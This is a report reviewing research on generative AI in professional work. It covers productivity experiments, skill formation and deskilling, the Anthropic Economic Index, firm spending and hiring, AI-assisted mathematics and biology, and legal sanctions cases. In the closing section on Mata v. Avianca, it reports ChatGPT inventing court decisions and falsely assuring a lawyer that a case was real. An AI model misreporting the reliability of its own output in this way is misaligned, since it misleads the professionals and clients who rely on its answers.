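In Noy and Zhang's 2023 randomised experiment with 453 professionals, those who could use ChatGPT finished their writing tasks in 40% less time, and the quality of their texts rose by 18%. Margondai and colleagues note that weaker writers improved the most.

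*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three randomised experiments run by Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave some programmers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, the pieces of finished code that programmers submit for review. Many programmers with access didn't use the tool, and at Microsoft only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who took it up because their company had offered it. Across 4,867 programmers, Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 26%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, recent hires and junior staff were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

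The size of this gain is uncertain for other reasons too. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Including that experiment, which requires assumptions about who used Copilot, lowers the estimate to 21%. Programmers can also submit more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture the share of code that compiled successfully fell by 17%.

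In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group 18 tasks modelled on their daily work. According to Margondai and colleagues, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. But on another task, just beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", because a model may succeed at one task and fail at another that looks no harder.

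Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, note an exception to the pattern of novices gaining most. When researchers gave small-business owners in Kenya advice from GPT-4, the more successful owners improved their results and the less successful ones did worse. A support worker can often send a suggested reply unchanged, but an owner has to judge which advice suits the business. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' prediction that AI adds more value for people with good judgement, though revenue is only a rough sign of judgement.

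### Experienced programmers and the speed they imagined

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested only experts. Its 16 programmers had worked on their own open-source project for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive by splitting up the work, as they could when Cui and colleagues counted pull requests.

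The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These tasks took 19% longer than the others, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119. The programmers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed it had taken 80. Economists forecast about 61 minutes, and machine-learning experts about 62.

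Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They stress that many of these are specific to the setting. People who have worked on the same code for years have little to learn from an assistant that is new to it.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more varied projects.

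| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Members of the original group, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New group, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Holding back these tasks can make the measured time saving too small. Suppose, for example, a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI saves 48 minutes on each of five tasks and nothing on the others. AI then cuts the total time by 40%. If the programmer holds back four of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving is only 13%.

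TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks the programmers had expected AI to speed up considerably. This suggests the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much.

METR thinks programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and the models have improved greatly since. The earlier slowdown result is therefore out of date, but people's estimates of their own speed remain doubtful. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier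 study.

METR also analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. They appeared to work about 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for. METR treats this as an upper limit on the true gain, because finishing some tasks ten times faster doesn't mean producing ten times as much value.

### Why firms might hire fewer of the people who gain most

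Junior employment has lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, although firms might be expected to hire more novices if AI helps them most. The trials don't rule out this lag, because they compared novices who have AI with novices who don't. A firm deciding whether to hire a novice compares that novice, working with AI, to the other ways of getting the work done.

One possible reason for hiring fewer novices is that AI supplies what they lacked. Suppose a senior lawyer accepts 40% of contract summaries written by a junior alone, 70% of those written by a junior using AI, and 65% of those written by AI alone (invented figures). A trial comparing juniors with and without AI would show a gain of 30 percentage points, but the firm gains only 5 points by employing a junior to use the AI instead of using AI alone. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment who submitted ChatGPT's text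 with little or no editing may also have added little to what ChatGPT produced alone.

Seniors may also give work directly to AI. A law partner asks an associate for a first draft because the partner's time is more expensive. If briefing an AI and checking its draft takes the partner no longer than briefing an associate and checking theirs, the associate's salary becomes an extra cost. The partner may then stop asking the associate, even if the associate would produce a somewhat better draft with AI.

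A third possible explanation for a fall in junior jobs is that each junior's output rises faster than demand. If 100 juniors answer a company's routine customer questions and each becomes 34% more productive, the company needs only about 75 of them, unless customers ask more questions. But this explains the fall only if juniors and seniors do different work. If they do the same work, AI makes juniors cheaper per question answered, and a company that needs fewer people should cut seniors instead.

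Different evidence would support each explanation. If AI supplies what novices lacked, it should do almost as well alone as with a novice. If seniors now delegate to AI, a senior with AI should do about as much work as a senior with both AI and a junior, at lower cost. If limited demand is the cause, junior jobs should fall most where the amount of work is roughly fixed, as in legally required audits, and stay steadier where lower prices attract more customers.

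*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment that could test the first explanation. Programmers in India do two sets of seven tasks, with 3.5 hours per set, using AI tools of different strengths. The same models also attempt every task alone. Because the tasks are fixed, the experiment can't show whether cheaper software leads customers to order more of it.

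### A hidden flaw in an AI agent's work

In the early trials, most novices received suggestions that they could accept or reject one at a time. An agent can carry out a whole task, so the person using it has to decide what it should do and whether the result is sound. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft studied how professionals make these decisions. They observed 20 employees of a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design.

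The task came from a hiring test for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes, a programming agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and data on how a company's employees spent their working time. They had to build a first version of a model that predicts which employees will leave, and explain whether it was worth developing further. Job applicants had been given several days but no AI for the same task.

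The instructions said that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute and consider what a model based on it could show. The agent's default solution contained an error called label leakage. For example, an agent might label everyone who works more than 50 hours a week and rarely meets their manager as a likely leaver. If it then trains a model to predict this label from working hours and meetings, the model only relearns that rule. Its predictions will match the label more than 90% of the time without showing anything about who actually leaves.

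Ma and colleagues classed 8 participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' self-reported experience and confidence in data science. The groups did not match job titles, since some product managers and engineers also had the relevant skills.

| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for the validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
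| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 51% | 22% |
| Label leakage among those who built a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

None of the 11 people whose models contained label leakage noticed it. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, showed in the interview or their work that they were aware of the problem. Expertise therefore helped, but most experts who built a model still missed the leakage, which made their models useless.

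Participants who understood their work well tended to finish less of it. The seven with the highest understanding scores completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding could be scored. One designer pasted the instructions into the agent, then asked it whether the result met the requirements. The designer completed everything but could not explain how the model worked. A data scientist who explored the data step by step understood the analysis fully but completed only an eighth of the task.

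Experts who delegated heavily lost their advantage. One left the work to three additional agents, didn't look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. Two participants asked the agent to check itself and completed every part of the task, but both missed the leakage.

Much of this conflict between finishing and understanding comes from the time limit. With a whole day, the careful data scientist could probably have finished, but the designer would still have lacked the knowledge to find the error. Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies, since they tested one task at one company, and the difference in validity between experts and novices could be due to chance. A stronger model might also avoid this error, but its users would then have to find less obvious ones.

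The study also gives a reason to doubt reviewers who work without AI. In a second part, participants had to find flaws in an analysis supposedly done by someone else. Most caught the errors that were visible in the text, but nobody noticed that the text interpreted a negative correlation when the results showed practically none.

Participants' impressions of their own work were unreliable. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but the results were no better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the work than they had said they would be, and none was more involved. A manager who asks staff whether they check AI's work may therefore get inaccurate answers, even from staff who are being honest.

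### Learning a new skill with AI

The novices in Ma and colleagues' study could become experts with practice, but only if they learn from work that an agent does for them. Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a tool for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

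Anthropic, where the researchers worked, reports that the group with AI scored 50% on the quiz and the group without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about errors because they made more of them and had to fix them.

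Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The trial therefore shows what can happen when programmers, junior or experienced, learn something new.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of the 26 in the AI group into six patterns:

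| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the writing to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
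| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the group that worked without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged 33%. These averages don't establish that juniors can use AI without harm if they ask the right questions, because the participants chose how to use the assistant, and more curious or more skilled people may be more likely to ask about concepts. Researchers would have to assign people to the patterns at random to find out whether the questions themselves help.

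In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Firms that ask trainees to practise without AI could face the same problem.

Trials with other tasks have found similar losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the comparison group in mathematics practice, but 17% worse in an exam without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports several randomised trials with 1,222 people in total, on tasks including mathematics and reading. People given AI did better while they had it, but once it was gone they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.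 Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers.

In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help also did worse afterwards. This evidence is weaker because those who asked may have found the puzzles harder to begin with. Making help cheaper did lead people to ask for it more often.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants worked on a business problem with or without AI, then answered questions about the same problem unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and less educated participants did modestly better. But they may only have remembered what the AI had told them, since they didn't have to solve a new problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found signs that customer-support workers learned from their AI assistant.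 Support work may be easier to learn this way than programming, because a worker can reuse a good reply the next time a customer has the same problem.

How people learn with AI may also depend on what they expect to have to do without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that suggests AI was doing the work was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two major contests that prohibit AI. People who make these teams are unusual, so the records can't show whether the prospect of an exam without AI changes how others learn. Still, the same pattern of practice can evidently reflect different ways of using AI.

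### Losing a skill that one already has

Experts could also lose skills they already have. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. When working without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

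If lost skill explained the whole fall, the doctors would have missed adenomas in about 6 of every 100 patients, or about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found. But the study was observational, and critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. They also note that only 19 doctors took part, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. They argue that a large loss of skill would be expected to reduce the average number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on it.

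Given these objections, the cause of the fall remains uncertain. A better study would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients without it. Even a small loss of skill would matter in hospitals where AI is sometimes unavailable or where doctors are expected to notice what it misses.

Older technologies have been studied over longer periods. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. This suggests that people who hand over part of their work don't necessarily lose the ability to do it. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial could leave both the decisions and the coding to AI, and those who did learned little.

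Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they supervise a system that usually works and have to take over when it fails. In a 2014 study that Margondai and colleagues cite, Casner and colleagues found that pilots who fly with automation largely keep their manual skills but lose some of their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Shen and Tamkin's participants also showed the largest gap in finding errors. If AI affects lawyers in the same way, those who have used it for years may still be able to draft a clause by hand but be slower to notice that a contract has the wrong one.

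Most of the trials tested people immediately after they had used AI, and a few minutes with a new programming tool may not show how AI affects skills over a career. Employers' data will not fill this gap on its own. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the systems that track AI use mostly capture how people apply skills they already have, and reveal little about whether they are learning new ones. A law firm may see from its records that trainees now review contracts in half the time, but it would have to test them without AI to find out whether they could spot a dangerous clause themselves.

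## Records, surveys and cases of AI in professional work

AI companies hold records of how people use their models in everyday work, outside any trial. The best-known published analysis is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do.

### How the Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations

For the Index, Claude reads anonymised conversations and assigns each to one of five types. Two types count as automating use. In a directive conversation, the person hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude does it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the person also leaves the work to Claude but sends back reactions, for example asking for a more casual version of an email. The other three types count as complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation. The person works through a task with Claude in several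 rounds, asks it to comment on their own work, or asks it to explain something.

Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of the Index, gives figures for Claude.ai, its chat website, from which the shares for August 2025 can be worked out:

| Month | Complementary use | Automating use | Directive conversations (part of automating use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
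| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In February 2026, 53% of conversations on the website were complementary, according to PPC Land. That share has moved little since the autumn of 2025. In January, Anthropic judged that the long-run trend was still towards automation but that the August figure had exaggerated its speed.

Companies that connect Claude to their own software use it differently. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of this business use was automation. The share fell sharply by February 2026, but that may have little to do with how people work. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) explains that its programming agent, Claude Code, accounts for a growing part of this traffic and splits each job into many small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks.

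Claude Code also makes the trend on the website harder to interpret, because programmers have been moving their work from the website to Claude Code. If the website has 50 complementary and 50 automating conversations, and ten of the automating ones move to Claude Code, the complementary share on the website rises from 50% to 56%, even though people delegate as much as before.

How much people delegate also depends on the product. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products, and about two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task. For a blog post or article, the median chat took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Data from the chat website alone therefore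 understate the share of automating use.

Two findings in the Index suggest that skilled people stay involved. Work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many human turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude also wrote more per turn. People who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less than newer users, and their conversations succeeded more often, by about four percentage points after adjusting for task, model and country. But Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results had probably stopped using it before Anthropic took its sample.

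### What conversation logs leave out

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the occupations that appear in Claude's logs with US employment. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. The mismatch matters because economists use these logs to score occupations for AI exposure. When Yin and Ogut switched from Claude's consumer logs to its business logs and changed nothing else, the estimated relationship between exposure and employment changed sign. They conclude that the logs reveal more about how AI helps the people who use it than about whom it replaces, since a translator who has lost all their clients no longer appears in anyone's logs.

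Anthropic also acknowledges that its tool could not show how people used Claude's output after a conversation. A lawyer who requests a clause in one message and then spends an hour checking it against the contract counts as automating, while a lawyer who exchanges ten messages with Claude and sends the result to the client unread counts as complementary. Using the Index to measure whether experts still exercise judgement would put both lawyers in the wrong group.

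Asking people doesn't solve the problem, because they describe their use more favourably than the logs justify. Aigazine reports that 1,250 workers questioned by Anthropic's AI interviewer described 65% of their use as complementary and 35% as automating. The website's conversations in August 2025 divided almost evenly between the two. The comparison is rough because the groups were not the same, but it fits Ma and colleagues' finding that novices were less involved in their work than they had said they would be.

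### What firms spend on AI and on freelancers

Spending records can show whether a company stops paying people when it starts paying for AI, which conversation logs can't. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data on thousands of firms from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The data come from Ramp, which handles other firms' card payments and invoices and employs Stevens. The paper tracks payments to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid for freelancers in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

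These totals don't show that AI caused the fall, so Stevens compared firms with each other, reasoning that those that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT came out had more to gain from AI. Stevens divided firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, then measured how much each group's spending had changed by 2025 compared with the group that had relied on freelancers least. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the firms equally, such as a general downturn.

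In the group that had relied on freelancers most, the share of spending going to marketplaces fell by 15 percentage points more than in the comparison group, and the share going to AI rose by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that this group spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 less it spent on freelancers. In the next group, the figure was $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

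Even the lower figure is less exact than it looks. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, which fits better than $0.03 with Stevens's statement that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper. Stevens also describes the top group both as a quartile and as firms that spent at least 75% of their money on the marketplaces. Very few ordinary companies spend that much there, so it isn't clear what kind of firm the result describes.

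Another problem is that Stevens picked the top group by its spending in a single quarter, spring 2022, so it probably contains many firms whose freelance share was high only that quarter, such as a firm that hired a freelancer to build a website. Their freelance spending would have fallen even without ChatGPT, which makes the fall due to AI look too large and the price of replacing a dollar of freelance work look too low. Stevens acknowledges a related warning sign, that the top group had spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

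The records also leave out some costs. Stevens could not identify payments to Google, Microsoft or Meta for AI, or the pay of engineers who set up AI systems. The records also don't include the time of employees who now do the freelancer's work with a chatbot. In Patwardhan and colleagues' calculation for GDPval, the expert's time made up nearly all of the cost of a finished task. If the same is true here, the $0.03 covers the software but leaves out most of the cost of the work.

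Payments also cannot show whether the firms got the same work as before. Models did so badly on the Remote Labor Index in 2025 that firms are very unlikely to have replaced 3D modellers and animators one for one. They more likely replaced simpler jobs. Stevens cites research that found demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% after ChatGPT, while demand for skills such as programming machine-learning systems held steady or grew. Firms may also have given up some of the work altogether.

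### What firms report about hiring and output

Managers can explain why they spend less on staff, though they may not want to. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) points out that the researchers chose the companies for variety and don't claim that they represent the economy. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) adds that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

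One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. Its senior staff now delegate to AI instead of to juniors, and nobody at the company gets the practice that teaches analysts to doubt a result. Another company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent took over checking documents against the company's approval rules. Most of what the reviewers knew was already written down in those rules.

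Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised a company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited staff. Companies moved people to tasks that the models could not do well enough, such as reviewing code, judging sales prospects and making strategic decisions. At one firm, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. Someone with less experience might have accepted it, because a forecast can look sound even when its assumptions are out of date.

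These companies had all chosen to pay for Claude, so they probably get more out of AI than most. In a wider survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 AI agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that junior staff made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% later, and that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions passed while an agent waited for a person. If a session lasts five hours and Claude works for one of them, a model twice as fast saves half an hour. Some of the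 waiting must be lunch breaks and meetings, so the 80% does not measure how long people spend thinking.

Staff at Anthropic would need about half of their working week to read everything their agents produce, even in non-technical jobs. They are building tools to monitor the agents, and this work rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical knowledge and implementation, a shift in value that Agrawal and colleagues' model predicts. But Anthropic sells the product whose effects it describes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays doubts that researchers expressed to the Guardian about the motives behind Anthropic's report and its framing, at a time when the company could soon be listed on the stock market. A fast-growing AI company is also an unusual employer,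 so its hiring figures are weak evidence about law firms or hospitals.

AI's reported share of coding work at Google depends on what the company counts. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In October, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Both statements can be true because an engineer can steer a change without writing any code, for example by describing it, rejecting the AI's first attempt and approving the second.

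The 88% figure doesn't measure how much skill the steering required, since it presumably includes both one-sentence instructions and full days of redesign. DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its progress on AI, which would make sense if the human part of the work limits the pace. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes an interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. DeepMind's October statement deserves more weight than an interview remark because it rested on internal measurements, although the situation may have changed in between.

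### What workers use AI for and which tasks they want to keep

Most workers' experience with AI is very different from that of staff at AI companies. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. Nearly half used it less often or never, and firms don't yet know how these employees' judgement would hold up if they used AI regularly.

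Anthropic's June edition includes a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, linked to their usage records. When asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, people with at least 15 years' experience gave a figure about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations. The most experienced were especially likely to mention building trust and managing others. Senior people may be right that their work depends more on tacit knowledge, but they may also overrate that knowledge, as experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

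More than a third of the respondents guessed that a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year, whereas only 10% guessed that they were likely to lose their own. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and their prospects of finding a new job, and reported learning as much as everyone else did. Programmers who left the coding to AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial scored far worse when tested, which is a reason for caution about these reports of learning. The respondents were also unusual in that about 30% worked in computing and only 12% were women.

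People may want to keep doing some of the tasks that AI can do. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well from their own occupations. They counted a task as exposed to AI if it ranked in the top quarter of an index based on AI patents. Workers associated the exposed tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones more with emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person.

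Earlier research cited by Ranjit and colleagues found that workers are glad to hand over repetitive computer work but would rather keep judgement, coordination and dealing with people. The new survey suggests that AI developers may also be targeting tasks people enjoy. A lawyer might be happy to let a model sort a data room but not to let it draft the argument of a difficult brief, because that kind of work may be why they became a lawyer. Patents reflect what inventors hope to automate rather than what employers are automating now. Workers' wishes will affect the outcome only where they have some say in how their firm uses AI.

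### What the expert did in mathematics and biology

Surveys and totals can't show which decisions a person made in a particular piece of work. Scientific research is a good field to examine for this, because in some recent cases the scientists have described their own part.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge reports guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

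The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to take it on trust. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the 17-million-line proof the next day, after several independent checks. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is far less work than reading the proof. Mathematicians can therefore leave much of the verification to a machine. Lawyers and doctors have no equivalent, so if a model got ahead of them near the end of a task, they would be left with a result they couldn't easily check.

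The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 involved far less human direction. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9%). People had formulated the problems and decided they were worth solving, but a single prompt gave the model little further direction.

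Checking was the weak point. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. A sign error in an essential step would normally make such code fail, so the withdrawn papers were probably among the other 400 or so. Those need human readers, who may take weeks to check a paper that the model wrote in hours. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a low number, but it includes only errors found within a day.

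The human contribution is harder to judge in a discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. The system's function was still unknown in early October. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

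If Mestre is right, experts at Anthropic knew roughly where to look and the agents did the searching, much as a law partner tells an associate which contracts are likely to contain a problem. The agents' 21 hours would then be a poor measure of how much expert work the discovery needed. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing every instruction that people gave the agents, including those from earlier searches that failed. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether a good idea came from the model or from a person. Alpöge's statement is more useful because it specifies when the guidance stopped, though it too is one participant's recollection.

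Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all of the respondents answered before OpenAI released its manuscripts, and so also before the Riemann proof. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and some who think they are now less likely to stay may still do so. But if many do leave, mathematics will have fewer people who can choose good problems and understand the answers, even if computers can check the proofs.

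### When nobody checked

In most of the failures that have become public, someone skipped a check that would have taken a few minutes. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit in New York against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research, and the brief cited court decisions that did not exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, while noting that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

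Later cases show how an invented citation can get past several professionals. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute in California, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to a second firm, which used it in a joint brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing this part of the case, wrote that the brief had at first persuaded or at least intrigued him. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise any individual lawyer.

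Other judges have gone further and held people responsible who never used AI themselves. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama in July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco found that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had inserted citations from ChatGPT, and the other two had put their names to the filings without checking them. In June 2025, the High Court in England considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it. The court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator.

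Courts have thus treated the signature as a promise that somebody checked the text, whether a person or a model wrote it. This fits Gao and Huang's argument that liability keeps experts in the work. But these cases also show the limit of relying on liability, because every one of these lawyers signed knowing that they could be punished.

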